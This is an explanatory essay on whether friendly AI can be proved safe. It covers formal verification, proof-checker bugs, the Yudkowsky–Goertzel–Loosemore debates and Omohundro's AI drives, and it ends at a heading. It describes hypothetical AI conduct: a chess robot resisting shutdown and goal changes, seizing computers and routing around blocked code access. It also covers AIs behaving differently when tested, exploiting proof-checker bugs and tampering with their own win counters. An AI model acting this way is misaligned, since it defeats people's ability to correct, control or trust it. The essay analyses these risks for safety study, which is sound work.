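# Whether AI can be built with verifiable friendliness guarantees

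## What would it mean to guarantee that an AI is friendly?

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence that is more capable than people and has reliably good effects on them. Since 2001, some researchers have argued that nobody should build a very powerful AI without first proving that it will behave well, much as mathematicians prove theorems. Critics answer that such a proof is impossible, that it is unnecessary, or that the word "friendly" is too vague to use in a theorem.

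Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the work behind the term, defined a friendly AI as one whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, and left open what goes on inside the machine. Whether a chatbot is friendly in this sense does not depend on whether its tone is warm or curt. An unfriendly AI also does not have to hate anybody. The entry *friendly artificial intelligence* in the reference pages of LessWrong, an online forum, describes an AI that destroys humanity as a side effect of trying to do something else. Yudkowsky mentions a sceptic's scenario of this type, in which somebody asks an AI to settle a question in mathematics and it turns the solar system into computer hardware to find the answer.

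Such a machine would be powerful because of its skill at search. An optimisation process is any process that searches a space of possibilities for ones that score high on some measure, and it need not resemble a mind. The essay *The ground of optimization* gives a program of a few lines that finds the square root of two. The program starts from a guess of 1 and repeatedly shifts it a little to bring its square closer to 2, until the guess settles near 1.41421. If somebody overwrites the guess partway through, with 3 for example, the program still reaches the same answer. The essay counts a growing tree as a system of the same general type, since it keeps growing upwards after losing a piece of bark.

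Unlike a tree, an agent takes in observations and picks actions to bring about a goal. A goal can be written as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Suppose a delivery robot's utility function gives 10 to a parcel on the doorstep, 4 to a parcel back at the depot and 0 to a parcel in the river. The sizes of the numbers matter when outcomes are uncertain. If the robot maximises its average score, it will try a risky bridge whenever its chance of getting across is above 40 per cent, because 0.4 × 10 is 4, the value of turning back.

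A specification states precisely what a system must or must not do. It separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour but, unlike a utility function, need not rank anything. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification in every case the model covers.

### A heater that never overheats the room

Take a room with an electric heater and a small controller. The specification is that the temperature never exceeds 30 degrees. Once a minute the controller reads the thermometer. Below 28 degrees it switches the heater on, and the room warms by 1.5 degrees over the next minute. At 28 or above it switches the heater off, and the room cools by half a degree. With T(n) for the temperature after n minutes, the whole system comes to three lines:

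- T(0) ≤ 30
- if T(n) < 28, then T(n+1) = T(n) + 1.5
- if T(n) ≥ 28, then T(n+1) = T(n) − 0.5

These lines contain the controller's rule and a world model, the mathematical description of the surroundings that a proof relies on. Starting at 20 degrees, the room warms to 29 in six minutes and then keeps cycling between 27.5 and 29. This result covers only one of infinitely many possible starting temperatures.

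A proof by induction shows that the rule holds at every minute. It has to show that the rule holds at the start, and that if it holds at any one minute, it also holds at the next. The rule holds at the start because T(0) is at most 30 by assumption. Now suppose that T(n) is at most 30. If T(n) is below 28, the heater comes on and the next temperature is below 28 + 1.5 = 29.5. If T(n) is between 28 and 30, the heater goes off and the next temperature is at most 30 − 0.5 = 29.5. In both cases the room is still under 30 at the next minute, which completes the proof. Published proofs about physical equipment can look much like this. *A Calculus of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016), for instance, uses induction to show that an engine with a switchable coolant stays within a temperature band.

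If the thermometer breaks and always shows 20 degrees, the heater stays on because the reading is below 28. A room that starts at 20 degrees reaches 30.5 after seven minutes and keeps warming. Each step of the proof is still valid, but the model uses T(n) for both the reading and the temperature, so the proof guarantees nothing about a room where the two differ.

A better model uses separate symbols for the thermometer reading and the true temperature, and assumes they differ by at most e degrees. The heater may then come on at any true temperature below 28 + e, and a minute later the room may be at any temperature below 29.5 + e. The proof works only if e is at most half a degree. The assumption is now explicit, so somebody can test the thermometer against it, but the proof no longer applies if the thermometer stops working.

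*DesCert* (2022), a report on certifying safety-critical software, works through a room thermostat in more detail. The analysis needs assumptions about the sensor's error, how fast the room can warm or cool, and the delay between a change in the room and the heater's response, which can reach 0.7 seconds with ordinary parts. The report warns that writing requirements is subtle even for such a simple device, and its own inequality for limiting the delay is reversed, so that read literally it requires a slow controller.

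People often make slips like that, which is why proof checkers exist. A proof checker is a program that goes through a formal proof step by step and accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules. The finished proof is a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a simple program can check. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) describe the design as a small trusted checker paired with a search that doesn't have to be trusted. A person, a program or an AI can search for the proof by any method, since a bad proof will fail the check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes combining world models, specifications and verifiers for AI in general, says the checker can be a few hundred lines of human-written code.

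### Four links between a proof and the world

A guarantee of friendliness would need the same parts as the guarantee about the heater, and all four of these would have to hold at once:

1. The specification captures what people want.
2. The world model fits the world.
3. The system meets the specification in the model.
4. The proof checker and the hardware work.

A proof establishes only the third link, that the system meets the specification in the model. Its trusted base is everything it takes for granted, including the specification and the world model as well as the machinery. (Programmers often use the phrase more narrowly. Lean is a popular language for machine-checked proofs, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* applies the phrase only to the source code of the checkers.) *DesCert* writes the top-level claim for a controlled system as a single implication with six premises. One concerns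 the software, and the rest are assumptions about the surroundings, the room, the sensor, the heater and the person at the dial.

The heater's specification is a poor one. A controller that never switches the heater on satisfies "never exceeds 30 degrees", but the pipes freeze in January. Bad specifications can be much harder to spot. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe an AI system for translating mathematics into Lean that was given a deliberately false step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural-number power of 3 equals 5, so the premise is impossible, anything follows from it, and the false step becomes a provable theorem. In *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, Fedorin (2026) stresses that whether a specification suits its purpose is a separate question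 from whether a program meets it, and that technical tools do little to settle the first question. For friendliness, there isn't even an agreed purpose. Yudkowsky remarked that twenty futurists, asked which behaviours are friendly, would give twenty different answers.

The dead thermometer was a failure of the world model. A heatwave would be another, because in the model an unheated room always cools, but a real one does not when it is 35 degrees outside. The mathematical description of the program may also fail to match the program, in which case a theorem about the description need not hold for the program. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a formal description of the code that keeps copies of a database called etcd in agreement. Claude produced roughly the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with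 etcd. Across leading models, such descriptions scored near 100 per cent for correct syntax but only about 46 per cent for matching the real code.

Proof checkers can also fail. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar used AI assistance to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a conjecture about whole numbers, and published it. Lean accepted it because of a missing check in its kernel, the core program that examines proofs. According to the release note from Lean (2026), the bug made it possible to prove any statement. A week-old version of an independent checker had also passed the file because of an unrelated bug, according to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving the report. Six days before the release, they had fixed a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help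 of an OpenAI model.

These bugs matter only when a proof is written specifically to exploit them, but an AI writing the proofs might do that. Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category. It also lists unaligned AI among the situations that call for its strictest procedure, in which several independently written checkers examine the same proof.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test from April 2026 that gives some idea of where the faults tend to be. The test used a file-compression program with a machine-checked proof that compressing and then decompressing any file under a gigabyte gives back the original. Automated tools ran the program on more than 105 million inputs and found no memory faults in its own code, which is a remarkable result for software of this type. They did find two bugs. One was in the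 part that opens archives, about which nobody had proved anything. The other was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run, and so in the trusted base.

The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with one of the best-known correctness proofs in software, advise readers to worry about the proof's assumptions before the proof itself. They write that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", and that if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the proof's predictions no longer hold. Their advice seems right for friendliness too. Developers can patch a faulty proof checker in an hour and compare its results with those of three others, but they have no independent implementation to compare with a mistaken account of what is good for people.

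### Proofs, probabilities and passed tests

The heater proof covers all cases, which is the strongest form of assurance. People can easily believe they have this assurance when they don't. *The ground of optimization* states that its square-root program can start from any number, and trials from 1, 2 and 10 support this. But from −1 the program settles on −1.41421, and from 0 it stops immediately and returns 0, because the slope there is zero. Anyone trying to prove the claim would have found both exceptions.

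Sometimes a proof for all cases cannot exist, and the best available result is a bound on the probability of failure. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), from a yearly comparison of verification tools, includes a heated room that starts between 19.5 and 20 degrees and must stay between 17 and 23. A random disturbance with no upper limit on its size enters at every step. A jump of three degrees in one step has a chance of roughly one in ten trillion, but because that chance is not zero, no proof can show that the room will never leave its range. *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (2019) reports a result of this kind for another room, which stays between 23 and 28 degrees for 50 minutes with probability 0.98. Such a bound is a theorem, but it depends on the model of the room and of the disturbance.

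The weakest of the three is a record of passed tests. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That conclusion is only weakly supported, since a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37 per cent chance of completing its first million without one. At 95 per cent confidence, the test shows only that the rate is below about three per million miles. The inference also assumes that road conditions stay the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. They add that an AI system might detect that it is being tested and behave differently during the test, which is hardly a concern with cars.

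If the world model might be wrong, even a proof that covers all cases gives only a probability that the system will meet its specification. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof covering n steps will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose the heater model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any given minute. The guaranteed probability is then 99.86 per cent over a day and 59 per cent over a year, which has 525,600 minutes. It keeps falling over longer periods, and the designers of a friendly AI would presumably want it to stay friendly for more than a year.

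Researchers who agree on all of this still disagree about what kind of system to build. Some want a cleanly specified optimisation process because they think it is easier to prove things about. Others would prefer an AI whose motives and reasoning resemble a person's, so that people could raise, teach or persuade it. Neither may be the easiest to build. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy*, a 2013 discussion of the institute that published Yudkowsky's work, one speaker guessed that the quickest route to general AI was "some massive kluge of machine learning", whose architecture would be very different from one designed for guarantees from the start.

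The other dispute is over what anyone could prove about the system, whichever kind it is. The heater's specification involves one quantity, and two lines of arithmetic describe everything that can happen to that quantity. A theorem about friendliness would have to involve people, and its world model would have to cover whatever a machine more capable than people might do.

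## Is an optimisation process easier to guarantee than a humanlike mind?

Yudkowsky thought so, and his first step was to separate intelligence from human motives. People often expect a clever machine to resent its owners and to hit back if they mistreat it. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky traces stories about wars and alliances with AIs to the social instincts of the people who tell them, and traces those instincts to evolution. He gives retaliation and selfishness a section each, and the title of the second, "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait", is also its thesis. Thieves presumably learned to avoid people who hit back, so the urge to hit back spread. A program has no such ancestors. It will have the urge only if somebody builds it in, or if hitting back serves some other goal of the program. (The second route may be wide. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any advanced AI would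 try to protect itself and gather resources.)

The habit of expecting humanlike behaviour is hard to break. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of his chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, describes an experiment by Barrett and Keil in which people heard stories about Uncomp, a computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth. When the participants retold the stories or answered questions about them, they still pictured the computer in strongly humanlike terms, though less so than another group did with God. Yudkowsky compares the range of possible AIs to a huge map on which all of humanity is a tiny circle. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* argues that a claim about all minds has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a claim that at least one mind of some kind exists has as many chances to be true. The claims that every AI will rebel and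 that no AI can be friendly are therefore both probably false.

Lacking human instincts doesn't make an AI safe, because it would lack kindness as well as spite. Yudkowsky hoped to gain predictability. He imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport. Similarly, someone who knows the target of an optimisation process can predict where it will end up without predicting the steps.

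Rice's theorem shows that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program has a given behaviour, such as multiplying two numbers. Engineers can still make chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer can design a bridge that will carry 30 tons without being able to tell whether an arbitrary structure would.

In his chapter, Yudkowsky modelled a guarantee on the machine-checked proof of a computer chip. His example chip has 155 million transistors, and nobody can patch it after it leaves the factory. A human engineer chooses the next intermediate step, a theorem-proving program fills in the details, and a simple verifier checks every line, so a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI rewriting its own code might do all three jobs, inventing large changes and verifying that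 they leave its goals intact. He added that an AI able to change its goals need not have a motive to do so, just as he would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) kept the term "artificial intelligence" but thought "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. He judged that keeping a precisely stated property of the goal system unchanged during self-modification was relatively straightforward in theory, though later work on proofs about successors did not bear this out. He considered it harder to choose something nice for the AI to do, and hardest to find any property to preserve that would not wipe out the human species. An AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, and a perfect proof of goal stability would ensure that all its successors did the same. Even on Yudkowsky's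 account, then, a clean design helps preserve a goal but does little to ensure that the goal is good.

### A million chances to go wrong

Yudkowsky explained in 2013 why stability matters so much. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan*, a post by Sotala and a co-author, had questioned the strategy of the Singularity Institute, the organisation behind Yudkowsky's work, and treated the institute's aim as perfect safety. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that perfection had never been the aim. He wanted to avoid a "conditionally independent failure probability for each self-modification", meaning a fresh chance of damage to the AI's goals every time it rewrites itself.

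The same arithmetic wore down the heater's guarantee over a year. If each change independently damages the goals with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n changes is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each change an AI makes to itself has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the chance of failure over a million changes is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. Yudkowsky had a billion changes in mind, which would make the chance of failure higher still.

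| Chance of failure per change | After a million changes | After a billion changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 63% | almost exactly 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

He writes in his comment that over a billion changes, any independent probability of failure will add up to about 1. The bottom row shows that this is too strong. A method that fails once in a trillion changes would be good enough, whether or not anybody had proved anything about it. But by the rule that applied to the self-driving car, testers would need about three trillion changes without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a method is that reliable.

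The formula also assumes that p stays the same. If the first change instead carries a 1 per cent risk and each later change carries half the risk of the one before, because the AI is getting better at checking its work, the total risk stays below 2 per cent however many changes follow. The formula treats damage as permanent, too. If somebody catches and reverses 99 out of every 100 damaging changes, the risk over a million changes in the top row falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent.

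The total risk depends most on whether failures at different changes are independent. Suppose the AI checks every change by the same method, and that this method either always protects the goals or fails on the first change. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the method is unsound, the risk is 1 per cent after one change and still 1 per cent after a billion. A proof technique is attractive because it replaces a separate risk at each change with a single risk. But that single risk covers the whole trusted base, including the specification, and 1 per cent seems optimistic for a specification of friendliness. Some faults, such as those caused by the cosmic rays that seL4's developers warn about, would also remain independent whatever anyone proved.

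If each of n changes has a probability p of failing, and nobody knows how the failures are related, the total risk can lie anywhere between p and n × p. For a million changes at one in a million each, that range runs from one in a million to certainty.

### What "provably" could mean

Ben Goertzel, one of the best-known critics of this programme, once held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute. The institute also helped to fund OpenCog, his open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with something like the full breadth of human ability. In a 2010 essay carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he attacked what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", that building advanced AGI without a proof of safety will very probably end the human race.

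Goertzel had never found the argument for this idea set out clearly, so he reconstructed it as four claims. A mind picked at random from all possible minds is unlikely to be friendly. Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may soon drift into something with no respect for them. Once AGI reaches a certain level, it may improve itself very fast, which he calls a hard takeoff. A hard takeoff is likely to end badly unless it starts from a provably friendly design. Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He expected progress towards a hard takeoff to be somewhat gradual, with time to learn from early systems.

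He also asked what "provably" meant. He suggested it might mean that mathematics and some assumptions together imply safety, where "some responsible party" finds the assumptions reasonable. He asked whether that party would be the overwhelming majority of scientists or the institute itself. The heater proof offered this kind of guarantee too, but a proof of friendliness would raise the question of who gets to approve the trusted base.

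He objects that physics gets revised, which might make a proof based on today's physics irrelevant. But Newton's laws still work for bridges, because Einstein's theory agrees with them under ordinary conditions. The objection is stronger for a machine that might look for unusual conditions to exploit. He also mentions aliens who are waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before they eat it. No proof can rule that out, including a proof that a bridge is safe.

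More fundamentally, Goertzel suspected that any system with high general intelligence and realistic computing power must be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computation to build. Yudkowsky's airport example partly answers the doubt about unpredictability, because a driver's turns can be unpredictable even when the destination is predictable. The answer works only if somebody knows the destination and the driver never changes it, and a proof would have to establish both.

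Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, add that a proof would probably need big advances in several branches of mathematics, as well as a formal definition of friendliness. Goertzel had suggested "Joy, Growth and Freedom" as its core values in 2006, but it is not obvious how to express any of the three mathematically. If the proof also depended on the AI's surroundings, somebody would have to formalise those too, despite the complexity of the world and the lack of a complete theory of physics. They conclude that strong certainty about beings far more intelligent than people seems implausible. Yudkowsky argued that outright claims of impossibility cover every design anybody will ever think of, so a single working design would refute them. His argument doesn't apply to Goertzel and Pitt, who claim only that strong certainty seems implausible.

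Goertzel replied to the argument that value is fragile by saying that human values have changed over time, take many forms and seem fairly robust. However, people with different values still have a great deal in common, and a machine might lack some of it. *Dreams of Friendliness* argues that strong optimisation for only some humane values need not produce a good outcome overall. For example, a scheduling program for a care home might score comfort and safety but not company. If it can only change the existing rota, residents will still see each other at lunch, but if it can redesign the building, it may put each of them alone in a padded room because that scores highest. Goertzel's historical evidence doesn't address this case. But the case depends on a program that searches very hard for a high score, and not every AI has to do that.

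### Raising a machine like a child

People might be able to teach an AI friendliness even if nobody can write it down. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, credits Alan Turing with the idea of a "child machine", which people would teach as they would a human until it reached adult intelligence. Goertzel proposed something similar in a published dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute, quoted in *[draft] Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*. He pointed out that nobody plans to build a random mind. He would give an AGI a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly humanlike architecture, then "raise this AGI mind in a caring way" and integrate it into society.

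Goertzel and Pitt make nine suggestions for making AGI friendly, without promising a guarantee. They would build in the capacity for ethical learning, teach ethics in stages, give the AGI stable goals, and keep its early self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. They would also link it tightly to the "Global Brain" (roughly, the combined intelligence of people and their networks), encourage people with opposing views to reach a consensus, and create a community of AGIs that support one another. Finally, they would develop ethical theory alongside the software, and build AGI sooner rather than later, before people who care little about ethics can do it by brute force.

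The teaching plan draws on six kinds of human memory. Memory of past episodes, for example, lets people judge a situation by comparing it with earlier ones, and habits let them do the right thing without being able to explain it. OpenCog's game characters were to learn from human players in a shared virtual world, through direct feedback and by watching how the players treated others. The AGI would need some practice at sharing before it had lessons about justice in the abstract. Teachers would have to follow their own principles, because the AGI would be watching them.

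The charge of anthropomorphism applies fully here. Kind treatment tends to produce kind children because nearly all children are born with the same machinery for responding to it. An AGI would not have that machinery by default. Goertzel and Pitt partly concede this when they trace human empathy to things like an infant's physical contact with its parents and the ability to breathe in time with other people, none of which a text interface has. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers how to transplant human social drives into an AGI's source code, but one of its examples suggests that the result would be hard to verify. One child may take pride in an encyclopaedic knowledge of Disney princesses because the cool older children admire it, and another because the child loves the films. An observer who sees only the pride can't tell which motive is behind it, and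 the two children may behave very differently once the older ones lose interest.

Goertzel and Pitt recommend a less humanlike design for an AI's goals. People are not consistently ethical, they write, and often abuse power when nobody is watching them. It is also hard to predict how humanlike motives would change in something much cleverer than a human. They therefore prefer a few explicit top goals, from which the system derives subgoals. They don't require it to spend all its time on those goals, and they warn that writing a goal into a system does not guarantee that the system will pursue it. This is much closer to Yudkowsky's clean goal system than one might expect from the quarrel over the Scary Idea. In their experiments at the time, the top goals were things like energy, certainty and company, and did not yet include friendliness. The main remaining disagreement is whether to wait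 for a proof. Goertzel and Pitt admit that nobody can estimate how far their nine methods would shift the odds.

### Many weak constraints

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, objects to the idea of an AI whose goal is written down in one place. In what he calls a canonical logical AI, each symbol stands for something in the world, logical rules combine the symbols into statements, and a separate module splits goals into subgoals and maximises expected utility. His alternative is "swarm relaxation", in which many small units keep adjusting to one another to satisfy the weak constraints between them, and no single constraint decides the outcome. Motivation would work the same way, so no single faulty line could ruin it. By his count, about seven billion people are swarm relaxation systems with general intelligence, and no logical AI has it.

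A simple vote gives a rough idea of the appeal. Suppose 101 constraints each favour the right choice with probability 0.7, independently of one another, and the system follows the majority. The majority is wrong only about once in 77,000 decisions. But if all 101 come from the same bad lesson, they fail together, and the system errs 30 per cent of the time. Independent errors accumulate in Yudkowsky's calculation instead of cancelling out, because one bad self-modification can be enough to cause failure, whereas a vote goes wrong only if most of its parts do.

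Loosemore also takes up an older argument about the smiley faces, which began with Bill Hibbard's proposal for machines that value human happiness. Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky's AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky replied that people who argue like this imagine a ghost in the machine that reads its own code and sets it aside if the programmers made a mistake. Loosemore sides with Hibbard. He argues that an intelligent system would know its own reasoning can fail, so it would be incoherent for it to continue with a plan after its programmers told it the plan was a design error.

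This argument seems to confuse two kinds of mistake. A system that is wrong about a fact has a reason, by its own standards, to correct itself, but one whose utility function gives smileys a high score is making no mistake by its own standards, even if it knows that its programmers wanted something else. Yudkowsky's pill example also presents a problem here, because whatever makes a good AI refuse to change its goals would make a bad one refuse too. Loosemore makes a stronger point when he says that the danger comes from a particular architecture, and that builders could choose another.

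Loosemore's swarm relaxation architecture would make a proof harder, since its units may not stand for anything in particular, and it's difficult to state a theorem about such units. This would not have surprised him, because he had argued in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, a set of mailing list posts, that the systems mathematicians can solve are a "pitiably small corner" of all possible systems. One response is to build only inside that corner, as bridge engineers do. The two sides disagree about whether any general intelligence fits there, and neither side had an argument that settles it. The existence of seven billion people shows that swarm relaxation can produce fairly decent minds when none of them is much more powerful than the rest, but this doesn't show that it is safe.

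### Losing the race

Even if a provable design is possible, another team may finish first. Sotala and his co-author expected a team willing to use imperfect methods to have a decisive lead over one that insisted on pure theory. They preferred a strategy with a 40 per cent chance of delivering 40 per cent safety to one with a 10 per cent chance of delivering complete safety. Multiplying the chance of success by the level of safety gives 16 per cent for the first strategy and 10 per cent for the second.

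Yudkowsky replied that the 40 per cent safety figure is an illusion. He argued that anyone content with it will never examine the method closely enough to notice that the risk recurs at each self-modification, which brings the true figure close to zero. On these numbers, the imperfect strategy remains the better choice as long as it delivers more than 25 per cent safety. Both sides were guessing, but they had a specific disagreement about whether an unproved AI would rewrite itself many times before anybody could intervene. The post accepts that if a fast takeoff were certain, a proof would be worth pursuing even with a small chance of success, but it denies that anyone knows a fast takeoff will happen.

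The post also argues that a proof might be wrong, and that even a correct one would not cover the real system, because of compromises made in building it. A cryptography researcher who defended Yudkowsky in the comments gave the example of a theorem in a major journal that people discovered was false only after a student tried to implement it. Another commenter recommended several layers of protection, so that one error would not be fatal. Someone replied that a superhuman AI would probably find a single flaw that defeated every layer at once. Yudkowsky saw some value in alarms and human monitors, but only as a way to learn early that an approach had failed and drop it. He expected careless developers to patch the fault and carry on instead.

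A participant who spoke for the institute conceded that its design would probably not be ahead of others, and hoped to persuade the leading developers instead. That forecast has held up well. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks, and nobody proved them friendly before releasing them. OpenCog, the messy design the post referred to, didn't win either. This doesn't count against Yudkowsky's view of the danger, because losing the race to an unproved design would be bad if such designs are as risky as he thought.

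### Code that nobody wrote

The chip analogy relies on a designer who chose the design because she understood it. Developers of neural networks write a training program, but that program adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well, and nobody chooses those numbers individually. Yudkowsky's 2006 draft compares early hopes for such networks to alchemy and describes a path to catastrophe in which researchers accumulate working algorithms without deeply understanding how the combined system works. The networks are far more capable than the comparison with alchemy suggested, but his description of the researchers' position still fits rather well.

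The airport argument also has a problem: a training program has an explicit target, but the network it produces may optimise for something else. Goertzel and Pitt make a similar point about people. Evolution selected them for passing on their genes, but that hardly explains everything they do. The argument from evolved traits is also weaker than it was in 2001, because a language model may learn vengeful behaviour from text written by people whose ancestors profited from revenge, even though it has no such ancestors itself.

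The calculation about repeated modification depends only on how often the system changes and what each change risks, not on how anyone made the system. If a developer replaces a model ten times, with a 1 per cent chance each time that the new one has dangerous goals, the total risk is about 10 per cent. That is bad, but far from the near-certainty in Yudkowsky's comment, and people can test each model before they release it. An AI that constantly updated itself would change far more often, which would make the total risk large again.

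Some of the critics' plans have aged no better. Goertzel and Pitt's explicit top goals assume that a programmer can write a goal into a known place and have the rest of the system consult it. Loosemore's swarm applies best to current AI, since he likened it to neural networks, but he only argued that such systems can be robust and did not prove it. Goertzel's advice to build early systems and study them by experiment doesn't require a hand-written mind, and developers now do roughly that.

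*Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes building safety proofs into the equipment around an AI rather than into the AI itself. In one of its scenarios, attackers use AI to design a virus, order the DNA from a laboratory and spread the virus with drones. Under the proposal, the chips in data centres would not run an AI program without a safety certificate, and DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without a proof of safety. People could write the code for these checks by hand, unlike the AI itself, but they would still have to define "safe for humans" precisely enough for a DNA synthesiser to check it.

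## Must a powerful optimiser act as one agent with one goal?

Steve Omohundro thought that the choice between a clean goal system and a messier mind would make little difference in the end. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, he predicted that learning and self-improvement would push almost every sufficiently powerful AI towards the same architecture. It would not matter whether the builders had started from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. The result would be a unified agent, a system whose actions, taken together, steer towards one consistent set of goals. If Omohundro was right, anyone trying to prove such an AI friendly would have a single goal to examine. The argument has three steps:

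1. A system with inconsistent preferences can lose resources and get nothing in return.
2. A capable system will remove flaws of this kind from itself, or its developers will.
3. A system without such flaws acts as if it were maximising one utility function.

### Three pence for the same apple

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) illustrates the first step with an apple, a banana and a carrot. Suppose an AI prefers the banana to the apple, the carrot to the banana and the apple to the carrot, and will pay a penny for each improvement. It starts with an apple and a pound. A trader swaps the apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, charging a penny each time. The AI now has an apple and 97 pence, and after 33 rounds it has an apple and one penny. Philosophers call this a money pump, a series of trades that the AI willingly accepts but that is certain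 to leave it worse off by its own standards.

No utility function over the three items fits these preferences. It would have to assign the banana a higher number than the apple, the carrot a higher number than the banana, and the apple a higher number than the carrot, which would make the apple's number higher than itself.

Circular preferences can cause a loss even without a swindler. Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore keeps driving and never arrives anywhere better. Competition in business and evolution removes some flaws like this, but rivals can only exploit the ones they have found. Omohundro expected that an AI examining its own code would look for every possible weakness, including those nobody had exploited yet, and fix any that didn't require too many resources.

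### From choices to numbers

Getting rid of circles is not enough to produce a utility function. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what is. Their theorem is about preferences between gambles, where a sure thing counts as a gamble with a probability of 1. It has four conditions, or axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
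- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, the agent will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when it is low enough.
- **Independence.** An agent that prefers A to B still does so when there is a fixed chance that it will get some third thing, C, instead.

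An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. For a gamble with n possible outcomes, that is

p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

where each p is the probability of an outcome and each u is its utility.

The delivery robot's choices followed from its utility function, which gave 10 to the doorstep, 4 to the depot and 0 to the river. The theorem shows how to recover such numbers from the choices. Suppose the robot tries the bridge whenever its chance of getting across is above 40 per cent, and turns back to the depot whenever it is below. An observer can set the doorstep at 10 and the river at 0, because the top and bottom of the scale are arbitrary. At exactly 40 per cent the robot is indifferent, so the depot must be worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. Continuity guarantees that such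 a point of indifference exists.

The theorem doesn't include the money-pump argument, and it doesn't limit what the utility function can favour. A robot that prefers to drop parcels in the river can satisfy all four axioms. To predict an AI's behaviour from the theorem, somebody has to show that breaking each axiom leaves an agent worse off and that a capable AI will avoid that loss.

### The chess robot

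In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007; published in a conference volume in 2008), Omohundro described how he thought a unified agent would behave. He identified several "drives", tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. His example, which he used again in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose utility function rewards it for winning as many chess games as possible.

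The drives follow when the robot compares possible futures by the number of games it wins. It would win no more games if somebody unplugged it, so it tries to prevent that. More computers and electricity would help it win more, and its utility function doesn't count the harm to their owners. A better algorithm would help in every later game, so it also tries to improve itself. If programmers block access to its code, it might build a second machine to run the improved program.

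The robot would protect its goals for the same reason that Yudkowsky would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 games of chess next year, and its owner wants to add draughts to its goals. The modified robot would win 600 games of chess and 2,000 of draughts, which it would consider an excellent year. But the current robot values only chess, so it resists the change because it would win 600 games instead of 1,000.

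Omohundro lists three exceptions. An AI might have a strange utility function that rewards it for changing that function. It might delete parts of its utility function that take up too much storage. The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is more worrying: an AI in a conflict might add revenge to its goals and show its rivals the new code to deter them.

Omohundro also warns that the wording of a goal matters. If the robot's goal is to raise the number in the register that counts its wins, it can change the number and stop playing. Similarly, a heater controller that only had to keep the thermometer reading low could do so with an ice cube.

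The drives depend heavily on the type of goal. The chess robot's goal doesn't limit how many games it wins, or when and where it wins them. Bales calls such goals broadly scoped and suggests that they are the ones likely to lead an AI to seek survival and resources. A robot that scores one point for winning this afternoon's game, and nothing for any other, has no reason to survive after the game. If it already has a 99 per cent chance of winning, stealing a data centre can add at most 0.01 to its expected score. A strict maximiser would still steal the data centre if it could do so at no risk to the game, so a modest goal weakens the drives but doesn't remove them.

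### A utility function for anything

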